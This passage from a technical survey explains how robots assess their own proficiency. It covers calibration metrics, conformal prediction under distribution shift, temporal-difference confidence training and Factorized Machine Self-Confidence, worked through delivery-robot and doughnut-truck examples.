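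The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *F* and the result *Y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, give a standard way to split it, where η is the actual success rate among attempts that received confidence *F*:

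E[(*F* − *Y*)²] = E[(*F* − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)]

The squared gap between *F* and η is the calibration error. The quantity η(1 − η) measures the uncertainty that remains after someone hears the robot's confidence. It is small when the reports separate attempts that are almost certain to succeed from those that are almost certain to fail.

The table applies these scores to three ways the delivery robot could report. The last column uses the values from the first section, under which a dispatcher should send the robot only when its chance of success is above 95%.

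| Report | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Value per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.4% on every trip | 0 | 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.50 |
| 98% on pavements, 60% on building sites | 0 | 0.85 | 0.064 | 0.74 |
| 99% on pavements, 97% on building sites | 0.082 | 0.85 | 0.091 | 0.04 |

The 0.85 arises because five in six failures happen on building sites, while 87% of successes happen on pavements. For a randomly chosen failure and success, there is a 72% chance that the failure happened on a building site and the success on a pavement, which puts them in the right order. There is a 26% chance that both come from the same environment and tie. Ties count as half, which brings the total to 85%.

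AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so it is the same for the robot that reports 97% on building sites as for the one that reports 60%, even though the dispatcher would send the first into every trench. Calibration error alone is no better a guide, because it is zero for the robot that reports 90.4% everywhere. Researchers therefore tend to use both kinds of score, or to compare confidence with simple predictors to check that it does more than reflect the average success rate. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich do the first in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, and Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) do the second in *VLAConf*.

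Improving one property can also harm the other. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation* (Du, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a small AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on predicting what a person would do next in first-person kitchen videos. The researchers ran the model five times on each clip and combined the guesses in several ways. One method, based on pairwise comparisons of the guesses, separated good predictions from bad ones more sharply as the required confidence rose. But on one dataset its top guess had a calibration error of 0.70, compared with 0.24 for a single run. Every method was right only about 15% of the time on that dataset, so all of them were badly overconfident.

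These scores also need a lot of data. With 50 trips in a bin and a true success rate of 60%, chance alone will typically make a perfectly calibrated robot appear wrong by 5 or 6 percentage points.

### Calibration within each environment

If building sites rise from 20% to 50% of trips, the delivery robot's overall success rate falls to 79%. A constant report of 90.4% is then about 11 points too high. Separate reports for each environment are still right, because the robot's success rate in each one has not changed.

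The constant report was always 7.6 points too low on pavements and 30.4 points too high on building sites. These errors cancelled out only while the mix of trips stayed the same. If people are meant to use a robot's confidence to decide when to rely on it in several environments, that confidence has to be calibrated within each one.

The Brier score can mislead someone watching for this problem. After the shift, it rises from 0.087 to 0.179 for the constant report, but it also rises from 0.064 to 0.130 for the correct report, because more trips now have uncertain results. A fleet manager who sees the score double cannot conclude that the robot's confidence has become miscalibrated without checking each environment.

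Statisticians call calibration across many groups at once multicalibration. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) credits the idea to Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, who introduced it in 2018 in research on algorithmic fairness, where the groups consist of people. For a robot, the groups can be environments. They may overlap, so a trip in the dark and rain can count toward both groups.

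*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) multiplies each group's calibration error by how common the group is, then takes the largest result. For the constant report, this gives 0.8 × 0.076 = 0.061 on pavements and 0.2 × 0.304 = 0.061 on building sites. The weighting is a drawback for safety because the weighted error of an environment that makes up 1% of trips can't exceed 0.01, even if the robot reports 100% confidence there and always fails. Anyone approving a robot should therefore also check the unweighted error in rare environments.

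Multicalibration can need far more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that, to reach an error of ε, ordinary calibration needs a number of cases proportional to about 1/ε², while multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ if the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Halving the error then takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. If a robot maker uses a fixed list of environments, the number of cases is again proportional to about 1/ε², but the multiplier may be large because ten yes-or-no conditions can divide trips into up to 1,024 combinations.

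Data can also run short within a group. The guarantee in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) depends on having enough cases in every combination of group and confidence range that is common enough to matter. Twenty environments and ten confidence ranges make 200 combinations, so even 50 trips in each would take 10,000 trips.

Multicalibration covers only the groups that someone has listed. A robot can be calibrated for all dark trips and for all wet trips, yet be overconfident on trips that are both dark and wet. Fei and colleagues found that two changes together harm robot policies more than one would predict from their separate effects, so this is a real danger.

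### Conformal prediction

A robot whose confidence is poorly calibrated can still use it to decide when to ask for help, if someone chooses the threshold from past cases. Conformal prediction is a way to do this with a guaranteed error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe four steps:

1. Take any signal of uncertainty that the system already produces.
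2. Turn it into a score that is higher when the signal fits the outcome badly.
3. Compute the scores of *n* past cases that the system did not train on, choose a tolerable error rate α, and take the score in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest, as the threshold. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. For a new case, treat every outcome with a score at or below the threshold as possible.

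Suppose the delivery company wants to catch at least 80% of the trips that will fail, so α is 0.2. In its records of nine failed trips, the robot's confidence beforehand was 31%, 42%, 48%, 55%, 60%, 66%, 74%, 83% and 94%. A failure is more surprising when confidence was high, so the confidence can serve as the score. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, which is 83%. The robot should therefore treat failure as possible, and ask for help, whenever its confidence is 83% or lower.

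The guarantee holds if the next failing trip is like the nine old ones. The robot's confidence on that trip is then equally likely to fall in any of the ten gaps around the old values: below 31%, between 31% and 42%, and so on up to above 94%. Eight of these gaps lie below 83%, so the robot will ask for help on at least 80% of the trips that would fail, even if its confidence is not calibrated. The same four steps work when there are many possible outcomes or actions, and KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model, asks for help when more than one action remains possible.

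The company has to choose whether to limit needless stops or missed failures. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues set their threshold from successful attempts, which limits only needless stops. For the delivery robot, failed trips are the better basis for the threshold, because missing one building site is as bad as nearly twelve needless handovers.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the threshold is useful. If the robot reports 90.4% on every trip, the threshold will be 90.4% and the robot will ask for help every time. If it reports 98% on pavements and 60% on building sites, and the company has plenty of past failures, the threshold will be 60%. The robot will then ask for help on every building site and on no pavement, which catches 83% of failures. But if the company wants to catch 90%, the threshold rises to 98% and the robot asks for help everywhere, because one failure in six happens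 on a pavement and the robot reports 98% on every pavement trip, including those that fail.

That 83% includes all the failures on building sites and none of those on pavements. Angelopoulos and Bates warn about this kind of average and recommend setting a separate threshold for each group where it matters. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine past failures in each environment, which would take about 23 trips on building sites and about 450 on pavements. Separate thresholds would make the guarantee hold in each environment, but the robot would ask for help on every pavement trip, because its confidence there is always the same and so cannot distinguish trips that will fail from those that will succeed.

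A threshold based on few cases can also be far from its target. The 80% guarantee is an average over all the sets of nine failures the company might have collected, and about one set in twenty would give a threshold that catches fewer than 57% of failures. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases. With that many, the true rate for a 90% target is usually between 88% and 92%.

### When new cases differ from old ones

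The argument about the ten gaps works only if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered, so the new case is distinguished from the others only by coming last. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, call the condition difficult to verify and often violated.

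A robot's confidence can stop being calibrated when its environment changes. Suppose the first frost arrives and the robot still reports 98% confidence on icy pavements. If it flags a likely failure only when its confidence falls below 60%, it will miss every failure on ice. If half of all failures now happen on ice, and it still catches 83% of the others, the share it catches overall falls from 83% to about 42%.

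A robot's confidence can stop being calibrated when the mixture of familiar environments changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) shows that coverage, the share of cases for which the prediction holds, drops below its target when a harder environment becomes more common. Suppose the delivery robot gives a time window for its arrival, and the window is right on 95% of pavement trips and 70% of building site trips. If one trip in five crosses a building site, the window is right 90% of the time, but if half the trips do, it is right only 82.5% of the time. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that changing the controller can also shift the scores, so a software update may void the coverage guarantee even on familiar streets.

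The most direct remedy is to collect new cases and set the threshold again, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends for each new domain. This requires failures in the new environment, which the company hoped to avoid. Several variants of the method need less new data, but each solves only part of the problem.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to past cases that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the weight as the probability of a case under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. If building sites rise from 20% to 50% of trips and the rest are on pavements, each past building site trip gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each past pavement trip gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This works if someone knows the new mixture and results within each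 environment have not changed. It cannot help with ice if no past trip was on ice. Another version gives more weight to recent cases, which suits gradual change such as wear on the wheels, but it adjusts too slowly to a sudden frost.

Adaptive methods move the threshold as errors come in. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues point out in *When Environments Shift* (2026) that these methods guarantee an error rate only on average over time. A robot could therefore miss too many failures all morning, make up for it by being too cautious all afternoon, and still meet the guarantee. These methods are also harder to apply to a robot that hands doubtful trips to a courier, because the robot never finds out whether it would have failed on them.

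Rahaman and colleagues use a robust method that widens the safety margin enough to cover any new distribution within a set distance of the old one. To keep the margin small, they train a generative model to produce artificial calibration data that match conditions the robot can observe, such as traffic density. They tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, using ten progressively shifted environments and a target of 90% coverage. A planner with fixed calibration data often collided when it planned only once at the start. The robust versions met the 90% target and avoided almost all collisions in all ten environments.

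However, the generative model had trained on every second one of those environments, so the others were always close to its training data. Rahaman and colleagues also acknowledge that the size of the shift can't be known without prior knowledge. Robust thresholds therefore have the same weakness as guarantees of average reliability, since both need a limit on the shift.

### Confidence during a long task

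A robot's confidence should change as it learns more during a delivery. When it leaves the depot, before it knows whether its route crosses a building site, its confidence should be 90.4%. That should become 60% if its camera shows that it is at a building site, and 98% if not. These figures are consistent because one trip in five crosses a site, which makes the average of the two later figures 90.4%. In general, the robot's confidence now should equal the average confidence it can expect to have a moment later. A robot that always leaves the depot reporting 98%, then drops to 60% on every fifth trip, breaks this rule, and a dispatcher who noticed the pattern would discount its early reports.

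Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use this rule to train a robot's confidence. They begin by extending the Brier score to each moment *t* of a task:

BS(*t*) = E[(*f*(*hₜ*) − *Y*)²]

Here *hₜ* is everything observed so far, *f* is the confidence based on it, and *Y* is the final result. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that reporting the true probability of success, given what has happened so far, gives the lowest score at each moment. For the delivery robot, the best possible score is 0.087 at the depot and 0.064 once it sees its surroundings. In reinforcement learning, where machines learn from rewards, this probability is the policy's value function, and researchers already have good methods for estimating it.

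One of those methods is temporal-difference learning. A more obvious approach would train the confidence at every moment to match the final result. Temporal-difference learning does that only at the last moment *T* and otherwise trains each confidence to match the next one:

loss at *t* = (*f*(*hₜ*) − *f*(*hₜ₊₁*))² if *t* < *T*, or (*f*(*h_T*) − *Y*)² if *t* = *T*

Over many rounds of training, temporal-difference learning spreads information about results backwards from the end of the task, which reduces the effect of luck. For example, two deliveries might reach the same corner in the same condition, with a dog later knocking the robot over on one of them. Training on final results pulls the confidence at that corner towards 0 for the failed delivery and 1 for the successful one, while temporal-difference learning pulls it towards whatever confidence usually comes next.

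The experiment covered four VLA policies in simulation and on two real robot arms, a WidowX and a Franka. For each, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained predictors on some tasks and tested them on others, across 21 random divisions of the tasks. The table shows results on the unseen tasks for one existing failure detector, which uses the policy's internal signals, before and after they switched it to temporal-difference (TD) training.

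| Policy and setting | Brier, original | Brier, TD | AUROC, original | AUROC, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| UniVLA, simulated | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0, simulated | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

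The Brier score improved in five of the six settings, but the AUROC in only three. With OpenVLA and UniVLA in simulation, the new training made the confidence values more accurate overall but slightly worse at ranking failures below successes. Across all the methods and settings in the study, lower (better) Brier scores tended to go with higher AUROCs (rank correlation −0.69).

The result on the Franka arm is less impressive than it looks. The data contained equal numbers of successes and failures for every task, so always predicting 50% would have scored 0.25. The original detector scored worse than that, and temporal-difference training brought its score only slightly below 0.25.

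The method can also work without access to a policy's internal signals. For UniVLA, using the policy's highest action probability directly as confidence gave a very poor Brier score of 0.899 on unseen tasks, while a network trained by temporal differences on the policy's output probabilities scored 0.107. The gap arises partly because a policy's action probabilities can reflect uncertainty that doesn't affect success. When an arm is moving through empty air, for example, the policy may assign similar probabilities to opening and closing the gripper without being any less likely to succeed.

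None of this carried over to a new environment. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues moved a predictor trained on simulated OpenVLA tasks directly to the WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing. Its Brier score was 0.413, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by reporting 50% every time. So a robot's confidence and performance may both be unreliable in an unfamiliar environment, when its supervisors most need to know how it will do.

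### Measuring self-assessment over a whole job

ECE, AUROC and the Brier score all treat confidence as a probability of success. Supervisors may also want to know how long a job will take, how much help it will need, and how early they will hear about trouble. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) collect measures for these purposes in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams*, and group them under uncertainty, performance, time and events. They define proficiency self-assessment as a robot's ability to "predict, estimate, or measure" how well it can do a task in a given context and environment. The robot can do this before, during or after the task.

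The uncertainty measures include the correlation between a robot's uncertainty and its performance, and how well the robot can predict which new training examples would reduce its uncertainty. Another is a "risk-averse reward", which gives the robot separate scores for being right, being wrong and declining to decide. The values set earlier for a successful delivery, a failed delivery and a courier's trip have this form.

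Norton and colleagues' performance measures include progress through the parts of a task, how often the robot has to replan, and the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how the success rate on accepted tasks changes as the robot declines more tasks. If the delivery robot reports its confidence separately for each environment and declines the fifth of its trips least likely to succeed, its success rate on the rest rises from 90.4% to 98%. If it reports 90.4% everywhere, it can only decline trips at random, and its success rate stays at 90.4% no matter how many it declines.

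The time measures include the gap between predicted and actual completion time, how long the robot can work before it needs help, and the average time between failures. Another is forecasting time, the interval between the prediction of a failure and the failure itself. ECE and AUROC don't measure this interval, but it matters because a correct warning is useless if it comes half a second before the robot falls into a trench. The event measures count human interventions, repeated attempts, and times when performance leaves an acceptable range.

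Many of these measures describe how well the robot works, not how well it assesses its own limits. A robot that needed forty interventions and predicted them all assessed itself better than one that needed two and predicted neither. Counting interventions therefore tests self-assessment only when the count is compared with a forecast made before the job began, separately for each environment. Norton and colleagues call their list a starting point and note that researchers have not yet robustly validated some of the measures in experiments.

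## Self-assessment by robots that plan with a model

ECE, AUROC and the Brier score measure the quality of a robot's confidence estimates, however the robot produces them. Many robots can compute these estimates with the model they already use to plan. A robot that can predict the likely results of each action can simulate a whole task many times before starting and count how often it succeeds.

### Forecasting results by simulation

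A common model for this purpose is the Markov decision process. It has four parts:

- a set of states *S*, the situations the robot can be in
- a set of actions *A*
- a transition model *T*, which gives the probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- a reward *R*, a number that scores each step

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the robot got there. A policy specifies an action for each state, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. It usually counts later rewards for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

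*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Finding the best policy exactly means going through every state and action, which takes too long in large problems, so robots often use approximate planners. A popular one, Monte Carlo tree search, simulates possible futures from the current state, up to a limited number of moves ahead.

Israelsen and colleagues use the example of a truck that carries doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it and steal its cargo. A state consists of the positions of the truck and the gang. The truck receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching its destination, −1,000 if the gang catches it, and −100 for each time step on the road. A delivery after six steps therefore scores 1,000 − 600 = 400, and a capture after four scores −1,000 − 400 = −1,400. A human dispatcher who knows little about the planner has to approve or cancel each run.

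Once the truck has a policy, it can simulate a run. It takes the action the policy specifies, draws the next state at random using the probabilities in *T*, and repeats this until it arrives or the gang catches it. The sum of the rewards is one possible outcome, and thousands of simulated runs give a distribution of outcomes. In one example, 10,000 runs produced two clusters, one of deliveries and one of captures, with captures slightly more common. The expected reward *V* would not have shown this, because it is only the average of the distribution.

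### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Hutchins and colleagues introduced the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015, but in their system experts had to set the values by hand. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) describes an alternative, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, in which the robot calculates the values from information it already has from planning. Aitken and colleagues proposed the method's five factors in 2016. Interest in the subject grew when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme in 2019.

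| Factor | Question | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | If the robot follows its plan, how good are the results likely to be? | Formula, tested in simulation and on real robots |
| Solver quality | How close is the plan to what a stronger planner would produce? | Formula, tested in simulation |
| Model quality | Does the robot's model match what it observes? | Partial measure, for use during a task |
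| Alignment with the user's intent | Did the robot turn the user's wishes into the right task? | No general measure |
| Past experience | What do earlier attempts at this task or similar ones suggest? | No general measure |

The framework only reports on competence, unlike the competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues, which use competence estimates to set their level of autonomy.

For outcome assessment, the user first chooses a minimum acceptable outcome, *z\**. The robot then calculates the average gain above *z\** and the average shortfall below it over all simulated outcomes *z*:

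*G* = E[max(*z* − *z\**, 0)] and *L* = E[max(*z\** − *z*, 0)]

outcome assessment = (*G* − *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

The score runs from −1, when every simulated outcome is below the minimum, to 1, when every outcome is above it. Since *G* − *L* equals the average outcome minus *z\**, the score is positive exactly when the average outcome exceeds the minimum. For the delivery robot in the earlier sections, a sensible minimum is 0.5, the value of a courier's trip. On pavements, *G* is 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 and *L* is 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, which gives a score of 0.44. On building sites the score is −0.85. A dispatcher who sent the robot only when the score was positive would correctly use it on pavements and use a courier on building sites.

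For the doughnut truck, a minimum of zero means delivering within ten time steps. In the example with 10,000 runs, the truck used the best possible policy and the score was still negative, so the negative score was due to the roads and the starting positions. Israelsen and colleagues compared three road networks. The score was −1 where the truck could not get past the gang, low where it had only a few routes to the goal, and high where it had several.

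The score depends on the size of gains and losses as well as how often they occur, so it is not a probability of success. Suppose 60% of simulated runs score 400 and 40% score −1,400. With a minimum of zero, *G* is 240 and *L* is 560, so the score is −0.4 although most runs succeed. A different version of the formula counts only how often outcomes fall on each side of the minimum, and gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the same truck. This value converts directly into a 60% chance of success, which a tester can check against real results with the Brier score.

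A low outcome assessment may come from a hard task or from a poor plan. Israelsen and colleagues simulated an easy road network with a planner that had not yet found a good policy. Every run scored below zero, so the outcome assessment was −1. The assessment was correct, but a dispatcher who assumed the roads were too hard would have cancelled a delivery that only needed more planning time.

Solver quality separates these cases by comparing the robot's planner with a trusted planner that uses more time and computing power. The robot cannot run the trusted planner on the road. Instead, its designers run it on many sample tasks in advance and train another model to predict the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ of the rewards it would earn on a new task. The robot simulates its own plan to find the corresponding values, μ_c and σ_c. The difference between the two distributions is the Hellinger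 distance *H*, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap:

*H*² = 1 − √(2σₜσ_c / (σₜ² + σ_c²)) × exp(−(μₜ − μ_c)² / (4(σₜ² + σ_c²)))

*H* does not show which planner is better, or whether the difference is large compared with the rewards at stake. The formula therefore adds a sign and a scale factor *f*, which is the gap between the two means divided by the range of rewards seen in training. As printed, it reverses the sign and divides by 5 where it should multiply. A version that fits the worked values in the same work is:

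*M* = ±√*f* × *H* (plus if the robot's planner earns more on average, minus if it earns less)

solver quality = 2 / (1 + e^(−5*M*))

A score of 1 means the two planners are equally good, a score near 0 means the robot's planner is much worse, and a score near 2 means it is much better. Suppose the trusted planner averages a reward of 500 and the robot's planner averages 300, both with a standard deviation of 200, and rewards in training ranged from −3,000 to 1,000. Then *f* is 0.05, *H* is 0.34 and solver quality is 0.81.

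Israelsen and colleagues varied how many moves ahead the truck's planner looked. On a network of 13 junctions, looking six to ten moves ahead was about as good as the trusted planner, which looked nine ahead. On a network of 45 junctions, the trusted planner looked 25 moves ahead, and planners that looked seven or ten ahead were far worse. A planner that is adequate in one environment can be inadequate in another, and solver quality can show this before the truck sets off. But looking further ahead does not always raise the score. On the larger network, a planner that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that planners in that range detected enough danger to make the truck hesitate, which added penalties for time on the road.

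### Why the other three factors are harder

Israelsen and Ahmed note that researchers studying outcome assessment and solver quality have assumed that the other factors are ideal, as if the model described the task perfectly and the robot fully understood the user. Those other factors concern how people turned a real task into a Markov decision process, which depends largely on human judgment.

Model quality is the easiest of these to assess. If the robot has logs of past runs, a statistical test can show how likely its transition model would have been to produce them. But the robot has no logs on its first trip through a new road network. Testing is also an open problem when the transition model is a neural network or a simulator without explicit probabilities.

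Alignment with the user's intent has two parts, correctness and coverage. Correctness means that the rewards rank outcomes as the user would, and existing methods that infer a person's goals from behaviour could help to measure it. Coverage means that the states and rewards include everything that matters to the user. If the dispatcher wants the doughnuts to arrive undamaged but the model leaves out potholes, the truck can earn a perfect reward even when the doughnuts arrive crushed. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can measure coverage. One difficulty is that infinitely many decision processes describe the same task equally well, and a fair measure would have to give them all the same score.

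Past experience can include facts that the model leaves out. If fuel becomes expensive, the gang might give up a chase after a few blocks, or wait in ambush at places that are hard to escape. Another company's trucks might encounter this first, but someone then has to decide how much their trips in another town should count, much as a tester has to decide how much to infer about building sites from trips on pavement.

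### Reassessing when observations do not match predictions

A robot's forecast of its own performance can be out of date soon after the robot sets out. Rerunning the simulations continuously would keep the forecast current, but they are slow. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a full reassessment in a detailed simulator took 46 seconds on average, while checking one observation against the model took 0.003 seconds. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, therefore use a quick check to decide when to run the slow assessment.

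The check uses the surprise index, which is the total probability of everything that the model considered less likely than what the robot observed. For an observation *e* and a predicted distribution *p*,

SI(*e*) = ∫ *p*(*x*) d*x*, over all *x* with *p*(*x*) < *p*(*e*)

The index runs from 0 for the most surprising observations to 1 for the least surprising, and works much like a p-value. For example, the model might predict that the robot will be 10 metres along its route, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The index is then 0.32 if the robot is at 9 metres and 0.046 if it is at 8 metres.

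Before the task, the robot simulates its plan, reports its confidence and stores the predicted states for each moment. During the task, it calculates the index for each variable that its designers chose to monitor and takes the lowest value. If that value falls below a threshold, such as 0.05, the robot runs new simulations from its current state, stores the new predictions and reports its confidence again.

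Even a perfect model will trigger some reassessments. Each variable has a 5% chance of falling below 0.05 at any check, so a robot that checked three independent variables every second would reassess about nine times a minute even if nothing was wrong. The study that reported the 46-second measurement set a minimum spread of 1 metre on the predictions in its simulator, which makes false alarms rarer. But at a threshold of 0.05, the robot could then stray almost 2 metres without triggering a report, on a course only 4 metres wide.

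Conlon and colleagues tested the event-triggered method on a simulated robot that delivered cargo to one of three places, on a map with craters that could break it and dust that made it harder to steer. The robot chose the destination for which its confidence was highest. They ran 100 deliveries for each method in each setting. When the obstacles stayed in place, a single assessment at the start worked as well as the event-triggered method, and both beat a random choice. When the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge, the event-triggered method completed significantly more deliveries than the other two. In a separate test, the robot's confidence rose when the researchers removed obstacles and fell when they added them.

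Later experiments used a wheeled robot, both simulated and real, with 20 runs in each condition. The surprise index was significantly lower when the robot met uneven ground or a blocked path that its model did not include than when the model included the uneven ground. Raising the threshold made the robot's reports more accurate but took more computing time. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the reports with the same self-assessment repeated at every step. The results therefore show that occasional reassessment can approximate constant reassessment, but not that either predicts real success.

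The researchers also demonstrated the method ten times with a human supervisor. When a cardboard box blocked the route, the robot stopped and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box and handed back control, and the robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The supervisor was one of the researchers, and the box carried a printed tag that let the robot identify it and add it to the model.

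### Checking the designers' assumptions

A robot's designers make assumptions that a decision process may not include, such as that the camera works or that the wheels turn at the same speed. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) have the robot check these assumptions directly. Its designers list the assumptions behind each part of the software and write a small program, called an alignment checker, to test each one during the task. They also add a few progress checkers, which measure things like average speed or the share of the distance covered.

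The checkers' results still have to become a forecast. The planner estimates how much longer the task would take if every assumption held, and the robot multiplies this by a factor η:

predicted total time = time so far + (planner's estimate of time remaining × η)

To choose η, the factor that multiplies the planner's estimate of the remaining time, the robot finds the moments in past runs when its checkers gave results most similar to the current ones. It then looks up how much longer the rest of each run took than the planner had estimated. Suppose the robot has been working for 30 seconds, the planner estimates another 40, and the limit is 100. If η was 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3 in the five most similar cases, the predicted totals are 74, 82, 90, 110 and 150 seconds. Three of the five are within the limit, so the chance of success would be 60% if all five counted equally, but the method gives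 closer matches more weight.

Cao and colleagues tried this on three tasks. A simulated robot drove to its charger 41 times in each of four mazes while the researchers interfered with its camera and wheels. Another simulated robot crossed a grid that sometimes differed from its map. A real robot arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table, in 30 training runs and 30 test runs, most of them with altered camera settings. In the charger task, runs with more violated assumptions per unit of time took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. Halfway through the allowed time, the forecasts separated successes from failures well in all three tasks.

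Forecasts based on alignment checkers distinguished success from failure earlier than those based on progress checkers, especially in the charger and block tasks, where an overhead camera covered the whole scene. They also reacted faster to changing conditions. When the camera image deteriorated after a minute, the alignment checkers lowered the forecast at once, while the progress checkers took much longer because the robot had been doing well until then. But the checks took a lot of work to build. In the charger task, the navigation software took about 1,100 lines of code and the self-assessment over 2,700.

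Three of the tests with sudden changes exposed weaknesses. In one, damage to a wheel made the robot drive in circles. The checkers detected the problem, but it was more severe than anything in the training runs, so the robot kept forecasting success for a long time. In another, a person moved each block just before the arm could grasp it. The checker for moving objects did not work properly, and the alignment forecast stayed too high. The progress checkers lowered the forecast after 30 to 40 seconds because the arm was making no progress. In the third, a grid task, the researchers added walls. The alignment forecast took several steps to respond to repeated collisions because nobody had written an alignment checker for them.

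### A second model to correct the first

In their later work on meta-assessment, Cao and colleagues added a second model that estimates how likely the first model's prediction of success or failure is to be correct. It uses four inputs: how far the current checker results are from the nearest past cases, how strongly the first model favours its prediction, the share of the predicted total time that has passed, and the share of the task completed. If the second model gives the prediction a 30% chance of being right, the corrected chance of success is 30% when the first model predicted success and 70% when it predicted failure.

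| Task and model | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to charger, first model | 0.916 | 9.2% |
| Driving to charger, first model with extra data | 0.985 | 3.9% |
| Driving to charger, second model | 0.939 | 0.7% |
| Arranging blocks, first model | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| Arranging blocks, first model with extra data | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Arranging blocks, second model | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The rise in AUROC from 0.774 to 0.948 overstates the improvement, because the first model's AUROC measures how well it separates successful runs from failed ones, while the second's measures how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. The same difference applies to their calibration errors.

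The second model also needed extra training data. Training the first model with those data raised its AUROC in the charger task to 0.985, but it remained less well calibrated than the second. Two standard methods of rescaling the first model's probabilities reduced its calibration error in the charger task, Platt calibration to 0.7% and isotonic regression to 1.3%. Neither method can improve discrimination much, because both keep the probabilities in the same order. Rescaling may be enough if a robot's forecasts already rank its attempts well.

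### When the model is wrong

Small errors in a transition model can add up to a large error in confidence. Suppose crossing a building site takes 20 steps, and the delivery robot's model gives each step a 99.9% chance of going well when the real chance is 97.5%. The model then predicts a 98% chance of crossing successfully, when the real chance is about 60%. Running 10,000 simulations would reduce the statistical uncertainty in the prediction to about plus or minus 0.3 percentage points, but it would not correct the error in the model.

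Neither outcome assessment nor solver quality can detect an error in the robot's model of the world. Outcome assessment takes all its data from that model. Solver quality compares the robot's planner with a trusted planner that uses the same model, so the two can agree even when the model is wrong. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind the scores come largely from the robot's own version of the task and may be untrustworthy from the start.

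The surprise index compares the model's predictions with what actually happens, so it can detect an error that affects a monitored variable before the robot fails. For example, if the wheels slip a little at every step, the robot will fall behind its predicted position. But if each step goes normally until the robot drops into a trench, the index will register no surprise before the fall. Detecting an error is also easier than correcting it. If the cardboard box had carried no tag and the camera had missed it, the robot would have left the box out of its new simulations and could have reported high confidence while standing still.

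Assumption-alignment tracking depends less on the planner's model because it learns from how long past runs actually took. It can detect a faulty camera before the robot moves. But it also misses some problems, which correspond to two of the four measures that the DARPA programme wanted for self-assessments. The missing collision checker was a failure of coverage (whether the assessment includes everything that affects competence). The damaged wheel was a failure of correctness (whether the effect of each influence is known). The other two measures are fidelity (whether the predicted level of competence is accurate) and reliability (whether the robot maintains that level).

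The second-level model could in principle have helped with the damaged wheel, since one of its inputs measures how unfamiliar the checkers' results are. It would have had less information when a person kept moving the blocks, because the checker that should have flagged this was not working.

None of these methods can be relied on to detect a goal that leaves out something the user cares about. The truck that crushed its doughnuts by driving over potholes still arrives on time, and every observation matches its prediction. A checker reports a violation only if someone has written a rule about potholes.

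The remaining check is to compare the robot's forecasts with the results of real trips, as judged by the people it works for. This can expose a large error quickly if the company keeps separate records for each environment. For example, a robot may be 98% confident of success on each building-site trip when its true success rate there is 60%. If its confidence were justified, the chance of two or more failures in five trips would be only 0.4%, but at the true rate the average is two failures.

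## Self-assessment by robots that act from learned perception and policies

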